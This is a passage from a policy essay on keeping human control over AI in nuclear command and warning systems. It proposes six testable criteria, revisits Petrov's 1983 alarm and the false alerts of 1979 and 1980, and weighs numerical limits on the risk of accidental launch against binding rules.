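Diplomats have discussed human control of conventional weapons since 2014, mostly in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Su and colleagues trace the main formulas. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that people should keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting and attacking targets. This formula is useful because it specifies which acts people should control, but it fits nuclear weapons badly because planners choose most targets long in advance and crews carry out the launch themselves. It also leaves out the judgement that most needs protecting in a nuclear crisis, which is whether there is anything to respond to.

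The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reasoning is that "human in the loop" suggests a person guiding a weapon all the way to impact, which is rarely possible. It is certainly not possible with an intercontinental missile. But "appropriate" is hard to test. If a general says that 30 seconds of judgement was appropriate, nobody could use the directive's wording to show that it wasn't. Britain's position has the same weakness, since it holds that human involvement will vary with the weapon, the environment and the context.

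The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons comes closer to a checklist. It records that states want operators to have enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law. Operators should also be able to:

- exercise judgement
- limit the types of tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of use
- change the objectives or the mission
- interrupt the system or switch it off.

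Most of these criteria are easy to test. For example, an inspector can ask an operator to switch off the system and watch what happens. Some also apply to nuclear weapons, since a president can limit the scale of an attack by choosing a small strike option. But nobody can interrupt a ballistic missile in flight, so people must be able to stop the process before launch.

The ability to "exercise judgement" is much harder to test, because no instrument can detect whether a president is thinking or just agreeing. A tester can only check whether the conditions for judgement exist, such as evidence, time to consider it and freedom to say no. Studies of how people respond to wrong advice from a computer suggest that these conditions matter a great deal.

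### How people behave when the computer is wrong

Nobody has tested automation bias in a president facing a real missile warning, so the best evidence comes from other people who make serious decisions with a computer's help.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. All of the radiologists had the original scans in front of them and could check the suggestions against them.

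Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received unaltered advice. The version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but this matters little because the researchers planted the errors.

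Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. Many political leaders probably know a little about AI, though the study sampled the public, not leaders.

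During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot could identify and engage targets largely by itself while its crew watched. The psychologist John Hawley concluded in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising an automatic system (quoted in Parke, 2023). This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a human on the loop. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention", but people struggle to pay constant attention to a machine that nearly always works.

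These studies probably can't tell us how often a nuclear commander would follow a false warning. The doctors faced no enemy and had more time, while a commander would know that a mistake could kill millions and might be far more sceptical. Shanahan expects the bias to be worse in a crisis because of stress, ambiguity and lack of time. Erskine and Miller (2026) add in *Computer says, “war”* that people may defer even more to an AI system if they believe it reasons and seeks the truth as a human would. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source offers experimental evidence. The experiments do show that qualified people don't reliably catch a computer's mistakes.

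### Six criteria

Some of the groundwork for a test exists. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* gives governments a list of questions about new technology in NC3. It asks, for example, how systematically a state evaluates its systems for automation bias, and whether it has measurable indicators of overreliance. The questions are sensible, but they are open-ended and no answer counts as a failure. The following criteria are candidates for a stricter version:

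1. **A named person acts.** The process does not move on until a person on an existing list takes a positive action.
2. **The person sees separate evidence.** At least one report about the attack reaches that person without passing through the AI system that produced the assessment.
3. **AI content carries a label.** The label shows which statements an AI system wrote or changed, and it stays on until the last reader.
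4. **The person has a minimum time.** The clock starts once the person has heard the assessment and the reasons to doubt it.
5. **The person can refuse.** A refusal or silence stops the process.
6. **Failure leads to inaction.** If software, power or a communications link fails, no order goes out and nobody gains the authority to send one.

The criteria should apply separately to each step at which someone rates the attack, presents the options or orders a launch.

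To check that a named person acts, testers can read the log for a name, a time and an action. In an exercise, they can have that person do nothing and see whether the process continues. They can also have an officer who isn't on the list try to act. A state could technically meet this criterion by having an officer sign at the start of a shift for everything the system will send that night, or click "confirm" on a form the software has already filled in. The clause should therefore require the officer to enter the content, such as the confidence level or the option number. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) also calls for a firebreak between early-warning AI and launch authority.

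Separate evidence takes more work to test. Engineers first trace the path of the data on paper. Then, without telling the officers, they insert 50 simulated missiles into the AI system during an exercise and leave the raw radar and satellite feeds empty. The warning team passes if it reports the contradiction before the assessment reaches the leader. Saltini and Pan warn in War on the Rocks that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not a human is in the loop. This exercise would reveal such an error.

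A state could evade the criterion by giving its officers five screens that all draw on the same model. It could also let the radar officer see the AI's rating first, which would probably influence the officer's own. Requiring the officer to record a rating before seeing the AI's would prevent this. In the first ten minutes of an attack from land, the radars detect nothing, so the separate evidence might have to be a human analyst's reading of the raw satellite data. The analyst would catch a software error but might not catch a satellite error.

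Testers can check labels by planting a harmless invented detail in an AI-written intelligence summary a few weeks before an exercise, then seeing whether it appears in the leader's briefing and whether it is still labelled. This also tests Shanahan's proposal for compulsory disclosure. The work has to happen in advance because, as Shanahan points out, there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. The label has to identify particular statements, because otherwise it would be easy to cheat by printing "AI-assisted" on every page. Even an accurate label is a weak safeguard by itself, since the radiologists and doctors all knew or believed that the advice they received came from AI, and many still followed it.

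A minimum decision time is the simplest criterion to measure but the hardest to agree on. At a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make governments move more slowly and with more restraint. But in an attack from a nearby submarine, only nine minutes may remain after the first confidence report. A five-minute minimum would leave four minutes to connect the call, brief the president and authenticate the order. A state that plans to launch on warning might reject any minimum. A state that accepted one could still cheat by starting the clock when the phone rings, or by counting the minutes when guards are rushing the leader to a helicopter.

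To test refusal, testers have the person playing the leader say no in some exercises and stay silent in others. They then watch whether the software offers the same option again, whether staff treat silence as incapacity and call the next person in line, and whether crews have already received orders to prepare. A state could meet the criterion on paper with a "reject" button that leads back to the same screen. A less visible problem is that officers might know a refusal would end their careers. Testers could look for signs of this in the records. A command that has run 100 exercises with false alarms and never seen a refusal has a problem. The criterion covers only the named person at each step, because the military would object that a force can't deter anyone if every radio operator has a veto.

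To check the last criterion, testers crash the program, corrupt its data and cut the link to the leader. The system passes if it sends no order and transfers no authority. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would fail because losing contact with the leadership gives a junior officer the power to launch. Warning equipment needs a different rule, since a blank screen could hide a real attack. When it fails, it should show an obvious fault message and people with simpler equipment should take over, a fallback that the European Leadership Network also recommends. The dangerous failure is a screen that freezes on its last reading, especially if that reading is "high confidence".

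The Federation of American Scientists lists the performance of "human-AI teams" among the things that a testing system for nuclear uses should cover. One way to test these teams is to plant errors, but it takes many to show that the failure rate is low. If a warning team catches all 20 false alarms planted in a year, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). If it catches all 60 out of 60, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent. The exercises must also include realistic attacks, or the team will learn to dismiss every alarm. Participants also know that an exercise won't end in a real nuclear war, so a good score is at best weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

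### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet Union's new and partly automated satellite warning system. Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the false alarm.

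Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as the highest possible. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the protocol he was supposed to base his decision on the computer. No rule set how long he could think before reporting an attack, though he knew the leadership needed every second. He was suspicious partly because the alert had passed so many checks so quickly. He had also said in earlier interviews that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

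The table scores Petrov's situation against the criteria at the warning step, because he had no authority to launch. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which an AI system merges all the evidence into a single rating and shows it to Petrov and his superiors at the same time.

| Criterion | Petrov in 1983 | With an AI-fused display |
|---|---|---|
| A named person acts | Met, because he had to decide what to report | Lost, because his superiors get the alert without him |
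| Separate evidence | Met in practice, though the protocol gave it little weight | Lost if the rating replaces the separate reports |
| Labels | Met, because he knew the alert came from a computer | Lost unless the display marks what the AI inferred |
| Minimum time | Not met | Not met, and his superiors are already waiting |
| Refusal | Met in practice, because his superiors accepted his report | Weaker, because his report contradicts their screens |
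| Inaction on failure | Met, because the fault caused an alarm but no order | Still met if the display has no link to launch equipment |

Petrov's situation met several of the criteria in the table only because he chose to use evidence that the protocol required him to disregard. That should worry drafters whether or not AI is involved. Another officer could have followed the rules and reported an attack. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Such a report might not have led to war, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to fire.

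The fused display in the table resembles a tool that the Pentagon wants to buy. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two, and alerts that work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. Peck describes the project as a tool for space and missile threats and doesn't mention nuclear command, but a warning officer could still end up relying on its scores.

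A fused display might have done better than Oko in 1983. It could have given the alert a low rating because the other operators had seen nothing. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. AI could also detect the unusual readings of a faulty sensor. Such tools may well reduce the number of false alarms. The remaining ones are dangerous because an officer who sees only the final rating has no grounds for doubting it. If the display had also shown that the operators had seen nothing and that the count was five missiles, Petrov would still have had most of the information he used to reach his decision.

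### Consent after 90 seconds

In an invented case, a satellite reports several missiles rising from the Atlantic. Warning officers rate the attack as medium confidence based on the data. An AI tool combines the same data with intelligence about submarine movements, raises the rating to high and highlights one of four strike options. The senior officer on the call reads out the rating and the highlighted option. The president asks whether there is any doubt, hears that the system rates the attack as high confidence, and consents 90 seconds after the briefing ends. Officers check the president's code, and crews launch their missiles.

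A promise of human control over the "decision to use" nuclear weapons allows this, because the president made the decision.

Under a promise covering "informing and executing", the answer depends on the reader. Humans controlled the execution throughout. A government lawyer could say that they controlled the informing too, since an officer read the rating aloud and could have objected. A critic could reply that changing the rating from medium to high was plainly a critical action and that no human did it. The critic has the better argument, but the wording does not settle the dispute.

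The criteria give clearer answers:

- **A named person acts.** The launch passes. The attack assessment fails, because no officer entered the change from medium to high.
- **Separate evidence.** This fails. The officers' own rating existed, but the president never heard it.
- **Labels.** This probably fails. "The system" could mean anything from a radar to an LLM, and nobody said which statements came from AI.
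- **Minimum time.** This fails under any minimum longer than 90 seconds.
- **Refusal and inaction on failure.** The case doesn't show what would have happened if the president had said no or the tool had crashed. Only an exercise could.

These verdicts don't depend on whether the missiles were real. If the missiles were real, the president was lucky that the tool was right, because the same procedure would have produced the same consent if the alarm had been false. An investigator could also reach most of the verdicts from the log and a recording of the call, without knowing what the president was thinking.

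In defence of such tools, the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* reasonably argues that a president today would have only a few minutes to choose, and that AI support could allow a more careful comparison of the options and the damage each would do. A president who picks from the black book in 90 seconds without AI isn't exercising much judgement either. The criteria are partly an objection to launch on warning, which would remain a problem without the tool.

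But the tool in this case compared the options itself and showed the president the one it ranked highest, instead of providing a careful comparison. The need for speed would also push designers towards this version. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a product for commanders in general, and Arms Control Today warns that commanders under pressure may get menus of options generated by algorithms.

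The procedure could meet the criteria while keeping some of the software. The senior officer would say, "The warning officers rate this as medium. An AI tool rates it as high, mainly because of a report on submarine movements. Radar has not confirmed it." The tool would show the likely damage from each of the four options without ranking or highlighting any. The president would then have at least the minimum time before anyone could send an order. This would add several minutes, and in an attack from a nearby submarine it might mean losing the silo-based missiles. A state that can't accept that loss should say so openly, since it has decided that speed matters more than the president's chance to find a mistake.

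### The objection to precise rules

Precise rules can invite minimal compliance, a problem similar to one found with most safety rules. If the rule requires five minutes, five minutes will become the target, and staff may stop asking whether the president needs eight. Officials may also stop worrying about dangers that aren't on the list. But a vague rule doesn't produce better behaviour, and it lets a state claim success after 90 seconds. A drafter can reduce the problem by keeping the general duty of human control alongside the criteria, so that passing all six doesn't prove compliance. Testers can also keep changing the planted errors, so that staff can't prepare just enough to pass.

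Another worry is that publishing the criteria would reveal secret procedures. An enemy who knows that the president must wait five minutes could time an attack around the delay. An enemy could also jam the sensor that supplies the separate evidence, or target the people named in the criteria. A state can deal with most of this by publishing the criteria but keeping the times, names and sensors secret. For example, it could announce that it has a minimum waiting time and tests it twice a year, without saying how long it is. Much of the rest is already public, including the president's code card and the need for two crew members to act together. The drawback of withholding the details is that foreign governments couldn't tell whether the minimum was five minutes or five seconds.

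The roundtable's participants found that, secrecy aside, policymakers often don't understand current AI models well enough to write precise rules, while developers don't understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their systems would behave in them. This is a good argument against rules about how a model must work internally. It is much weaker against these six criteria, because a tester can check whether an officer noticed that 50 reported missiles didn't exist without understanding the neural network.

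In the September 2026 speech *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential danger may come from AI shaping what commanders believe to be true, including through conventional systems far from the nuclear force. The criteria only partly address this risk. After six months of AI-written summaries that describe a rival as preparing for war, a president may find an alarm believable even with a separate radar report, clear labels and ten minutes to think. The tracer test could show how far such summaries travel, but an exercise lasting a few hours cannot measure how six months of reading them has affected a leader's judgement.

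## Setting a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch

The rules discussed so far specify who must act, what they must see or which software they may not use. A state could instead promise to keep its risk of an accidental launch below an agreed limit. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose keeping this risk under 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could then use any mix of AI, older equipment and people that met the limit.

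Supporters of a numerical limit argue that keeping a human in the loop, or excluding certain types of AI, doesn't guarantee a low risk of accidental launch. New kinds of AI may fail in ways that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, whereas a limit on the risk itself applies to any technology, from floppy disks to the newest models.

The limit has to cover both accidental and inadvertent launches. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines an accidental launch as one that leaders didn't order, and an inadvertent launch as one they ordered because they wrongly believed they were under attack. Saltini and Pan use the two words more loosely, but their main example is a false warning that leads to a strike. A treaty that limited only accidental launches in the narrow sense would miss that case.

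### What happened to the reactor regulator's number

Saltini and Pan take their model from civil nuclear power. American regulators originally required reactors to have backup safety systems without calculating how likely any particular accident was. A 1975 study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a set of methods for estimating those probabilities, and regulators used it more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation, a limit one-tenth as strict as Saltini and Pan's.

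The NRC explains this kind of rule with a skydiving example. The regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

Saltini and Pan say that the NRC later refined its benchmark into more workable standards. But according to the regulator's own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC never settled on a working definition of a "large release". In 1990 its staff proposed one based on the amount of radioactivity that could quickly kill at least one person near a typical site. By 1993 they had found that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million frequency, would be far stricter than the public health goals it was supposed to serve. The commission ended the work that June.

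Two goals replaced it. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and if it does happen, the containment building should have at most a one-in-ten chance of failing. Together these allow a release about once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the original goal allowed.

A drafter could similarly split the launch limit into a cap on how often a false attack report leaves the warning centre and a cap on the chance that people then fail to stop it from leading to a launch. Engineers could at least collect data on the first.

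The NRC also told its staff in 1990 not to use these risk figures as licensing standards, because the uncertainties were too large. Reactor operators still had to obey detailed regulations, and the safety goals helped the NRC judge whether those regulations were good enough overall. The precedent therefore supports using a numerical limit alongside rules about equipment and people, but not as a replacement for them.

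Numerical limits on risk aren't new to nuclear weapons. According to Rowan's *A Perfect Record*, US officials use risk assessment to certify that weapon systems meet numerical and other criteria. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that a 1957 Sandia laboratory report discussed acceptable probabilities for premature explosions. Engineers can test whether a weapon's switches hold in a fire or a crash, but the risk of accidental launch also depends on what a president would do when woken in the night, which they can't test in the same way.

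### An event tree, step by step

An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong and works forward through everything that could happen next. (A fault tree works backwards from the final disaster to its possible causes.) For a false warning, the method has five steps:

1. Pick an initiating event, such as an AI system reporting missiles that don't exist, and estimate how often it happens each year.
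2. List the safeguards that could catch the error, in order.
3. Estimate the probability that each safeguard fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed.
4. Multiply the frequency by these probabilities to get the expected number of launches per year.
5. Do the same for every other initiating event, add the results and compare the total with the limit.

The table works through one initiating event for two systems. All the inputs are invented.

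| | Operators check separate evidence | Operators rely on the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| False threat reports per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that redundant systems miss the error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance that operators then miss it | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Chance that leaders then order a launch | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidental launches per year | 0.0000002 | 0.000006 |
| Compared with the limit | 2 times | 60 times |

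In the first system, a false report gets past the redundant systems about once in 500 years, gets past the operators about once in 50,000 years, and causes a launch about once in five million years. That launch rate is twice the limit.

In the second system, the operators check the report on a display that the same AI produces. When the AI is wrong, the display is often wrong too, so the operators miss 30 percent of the errors that reach them. The risk is 30 times higher than in the first system, although both have the same people in the loop with the same authority. This is the best argument for Saltini and Pan's approach, because both systems would equally satisfy a simple promise of human control.

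The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) stresses that each probability depends on earlier events in the tree. An analyst who measured the operators' error rate on ordinary false alarms would get 0.01 and use it for both systems. The leaders' figure has the same problem: if leaders mostly trust the operators, they might order a launch in half of the cases that reach them. The second system would then produce 0.0003 launches a year, 3,000 times the limit.

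The limit also has to cover all the initiating events together. If there were ten kinds and each got an equal share, each could cause no more than one launch in 100 million years. The limit seems to apply to each state separately, so nine states that all just met it would together have a risk of nearly one in a million per year.

### Why a clean record proves very little

No country has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, but that record is weak evidence that any country meets the limit. If accidental launches happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the probability of having none in *T* years is e^(−rT). This probability falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3, so *T* years without an accidental launch rule out only rates above roughly 3/*T* per year, at 95 percent confidence.

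Barrett and colleagues made a similar calculation for the United States and Russia. The 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent nuclear war gave an upper limit on the rate of about 0.08 wars per year, or about one every 12 years. Counting from 1945 to 2026 would lower this only to about 0.04. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, a state would need about 30 million years without an accident.

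Reactor regulators have the same problem, but a country with 100 reactors gains 100 reactor-years of experience every year. Each nuclear-armed state has only one command system. Even if all nine states pooled their records, they would need more than three million years to gather enough experience.

A state can test individual safeguards much sooner. To show that redundant systems miss fewer than one error in 1,000, testers would have to plant about 3,000 errors and see every one caught, which is feasible for software. Showing that operators miss fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 exercises without a miss. These exercises must use errors that the redundant systems have missed, because the systems would catch easier ones before they reached the operators. A software update could change the error rates, and the testers might have to start again.

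Testing the leader would take another 300 exercises, and no president will take part in that many. An assessor who gave no credit for the leader's judgement would replace 0.01 with 1, which would put the safer system in the table at 200 times the limit. Any claim to meet the limit therefore depends on an assumption about how one person would behave.

### What the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 show

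The best public data on initiating events come from an investigation by two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At the time, American officers held up to three kinds of conference when a sensor or computer reported something suspicious, each with more senior people than the last. The counts differ enormously depending on where one starts:

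| What counts as an initiating event | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conference on sensor readings or changes to sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference with the president | 0 | 0 |

Computers and communications equipment also produced false information by themselves. NORAD officials thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

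An analyst could therefore justify putting either 2 or 78 at the top of the tree. If 78 were used and nothing else changed, the risk from the safer system in the example would be 78 times the limit. But most of those 78 alarms were probably easy to dismiss, so the safeguards would also catch a larger share of them. The frequency and the failure probabilities must refer to the same set of events for the result to be meaningful. A state could make its risk look lower than it is by combining the low count of serious alarms with the high success rate on easy ones.

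The training-tape alarm of 9 November 1979 got as far as a threat assessment conference. Someone also phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, waking him to report a Soviet attack. He was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. An event tree based only on the formal conferences might have left out the call to Brzezinski. A State Department adviser, Marshal Shulman, wrote afterwards that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and worried about complacency in handling them (quoted in National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*).

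The 1980 alarms came from a single faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command centres by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June the bomber command's screen showed two missiles and soon 200, and within two minutes crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The alert lasted about half an hour.

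Officers realised something was wrong because their screens also showed the sensors' own reports, which were empty. The numbers did not make sense as an attack, and they differed between command centres. An AI system that merged the data into one consistent picture could have removed all three clues.

The episode is awkward for anyone who wants to calculate such risks:

- **The alarms weren't independent.** The same component caused false alarms on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. Multiplying an average yearly rate by fixed probabilities assumes that each alarm meets fresh safeguards, but here the third alarm reached a system that was already in trouble.
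- **A safeguard failed soon after engineers added it.** After 3 June they changed the software to recognise the error. On 6 June it didn't do so immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again, as the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president, admits.
- **The source was hard to foresee.** An analyst drawing an event tree in 1979 would have had to think of a message whose only purpose was to test the lines.

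NORAD then removed the space for the number of missiles from the test message. This eliminated the initiating event, which is better than adding another person to catch it. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985 testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier alarms but that false reports continued. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had released no figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s.

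On 25 January 1995, Russian warning systems mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time. People still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) recounts that a former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that it had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum.

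Barrett and colleagues knew of no other false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate retaliation. The 1995 case is therefore the only real evidence for the bottom row of safeguards in the table, the chance that a leader orders a launch. One correct decision in one case is compatible with any failure rate up to 95 percent. The 0.01 in the example is a guess, and any figure a government used would also be a guess.

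### Today's systems may already be far over the limit

Barrett and colleagues combined this kind of evidence in a model of American and Russian launches on false warnings. Their average estimate was about 0.02 per year, or 0.01 if leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis. In the main version, 90 percent of the model's results lay between 0.0002 and 0.07. Even the bottom of that range is 2,000 times Saltini and Pan's limit.

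These estimates are very rough. The model uses false-alarm counts from 1977 to 1983, assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one, and has almost no data on leaders' decisions. The method tends to give high failure rates where there are few cases, and the true risk may be much lower. But even without AI, it would have to be about 200,000 times lower than the average estimate to meet the limit.

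Saltini and Pan's numerical limit is meant to implement a more general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, but the two conflict. If the present risk is 0.01 a year, an AI tool that left it at 0.01 would meet the goal and exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000. A state could meet the goal by being careful about new software, whereas to meet the limit it might have to give up launch on warning. That could be a good idea, but it is a much bigger demand, and a negotiator should know which of the two is being proposed.

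### Errors that don't happen at random

Some objections concern parts of the problem that are hard to express as probabilities. Saltini and Pan themselves accept that risk assessments don't capture human behaviour, organisations and safety culture well. The NRC similarly concluded that how well people run a reactor plant is vital to its safety, but that nobody can quantify this the way they quantify a pump failure.

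The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes testing AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would give a more realistic figure than testing in calm conditions, but it wouldn't show how the same operators would behave after three years in which the AI had never been wrong.

Tension also changes several numbers at once. In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises like the Cuban missile crisis account for about half of the risk, although they occur only about once in 50 years and last a few weeks. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. One reason is that, according to Bruce Blair, NORAD gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions as much weight as satellite or radar data, and any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. During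 a crisis, the intelligence already pointed towards war, so one false report from satellites or radar was enough to justify that confidence.

If AI-written summaries exaggerate a rival's hostility, they could weaken the two-sensor safeguard without affecting either sensor. A yearly average would hide most of this danger, so a numerical rule should set a separate limit for crises, such as a cap on the chance that any single false alarm leads to a launch.

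The risk from deliberate interference is even harder to quantify. Unlike a random chip fault, a hacker can wait for a crisis and design a false signal that passes every automatic check. The 0.001 in the table might then be close to 1, and there is no meaningful rate of such attacks to put at the top. The National Academies describe ways to model an opponent, but these need information about what the opponent knows, wants and has. Barrett and colleagues concede that their model may underestimate the risk from terrorists who intend to start a nuclear war. It makes more sense to set a pass-or-fail test for interference: if an intruder controls any one data feed, the remaining safeguards must still stop a launch.

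Secrecy makes these problems worse for anyone outside the government. Saltini notes that command systems differ from state to state, so outsiders can't fill the gaps with another country's figures. The 1980 memo told the president that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but should fix the system "with a minimum of publicity". Such a government could produce a careful analysis, but nobody else could check it. If an official tripled the assumed reliability of each of three safeguards, the calculated risk would fall by a factor of 27, and each change might look reasonable by itself.

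### What the exercise can still do

Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

The reply works well for comparing designs. In the table, the second system is 30 times as risky as the first whether there are two false reports a year or 78, and whether leaders fail in 1 percent of cases or 50 percent, because those figures appear in both calculations and cancel out. An assessor who knew only that operators miss 1 percent of the errors in one design and 30 percent in the other would still know which to reject. This holds as long as the AI changes nothing else in the chain, an assumption worth checking. Drawing the tree can also reveal unnoticed paths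 to nuclear use. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* counts this among the method's main benefits.

But Saltini and Pan go too far when they write that promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without a guaranteed threshold. A threshold can also create an illusion of safety if nobody can show that a system meets it. A rule that two officers must enter codes before an order goes out doesn't establish how low the risk is, but an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a system obeys it.

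A number is most useful where there is no obvious act to forbid. Warning software is the main example, since a complete ban would also rule out tools that reduce false alarms. A drafter could write: "Before installing or updating software that contributes to an attack warning, the command will estimate the risk of a launch on false warning with and without it. It will not install the software if the estimate rises." This turns Saltini and Pan's general goal into a procedure that a state could carry out as part of its own safety reviews. The evidence can sometimes support this kind of comparison, though not a claim about one launch in ten million years. The clause should also require the state to count missed attacks, because software that never raised an alarm would otherwise pass easily.

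A numerical limit becomes dangerous when it replaces a prohibition. Suppose a government builds a dead hand that launches with no officer involved. Its engineers calculate a 1 in 100,000,000 risk of accidental launch per year, a tenth of the limit. A purely numerical rule would allow the system, and no operating record could prove the engineers wrong in time to matter. A government could also install better radars and use them to justify removing the officers who check the alarm, since the total risk would still be under the limit.

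The limit would also not cover some of the worst uses of AI. If an LLM's advice persuaded a president to respond to a real but limited attack with hundreds of warheads, the launch wouldn't count towards the limit, because it would be neither accidental nor based on a false warning. An agreement that includes a numerical limit should therefore state that no risk estimate, however low, permits a system or use that the agreement's other clauses forbid.

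## Applying the line inside a state

A government that accepts a red line needs rules that bind its officers, engineers and contractors to it, an office that can refuse to install a program, and records of what the program did. The United States is the easiest country to study because it publishes many of its laws and directives. Britain's general rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, make senior officials in the Ministry of Defence accountable for how their organisations use AI. France, China and Russia have published statements of principle but little about who tests or approves software for their nuclear forces.

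### What Congress has made binding

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, which covers human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, is a statement of policy. It gives no official a specific duty, withholds no money and sets no penalty. American courts generally use such statements to interpret other provisions and don't enforce them as commands. A commander who let software weaken the human role would go against Congress's stated policy but might not break the law.

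Congress has written much firmer nuclear rules on missile numbers. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs, and the fiscal 2026 act made that ban permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Anyone with access can count the missiles, and only a new law can lower the minimum. The Federation's overview of the nuclear provisions in that act lists nothing on AI.

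Other parts of the fiscal 2026 act do deal with AI, and three of them could help enforce a nuclear red line:

- A new steering committee has to assess, among other things, whether people can override AI through technical or policy controls, according to DefenseScoop (2025).
- The Pentagon has to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists the required contents as the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration.
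- Intelligence agencies have to document the limits, data sources and continuing tests of their AI systems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the provision.

None of these forbids a nuclear use of AI, but the second and third create records that an auditor could check.

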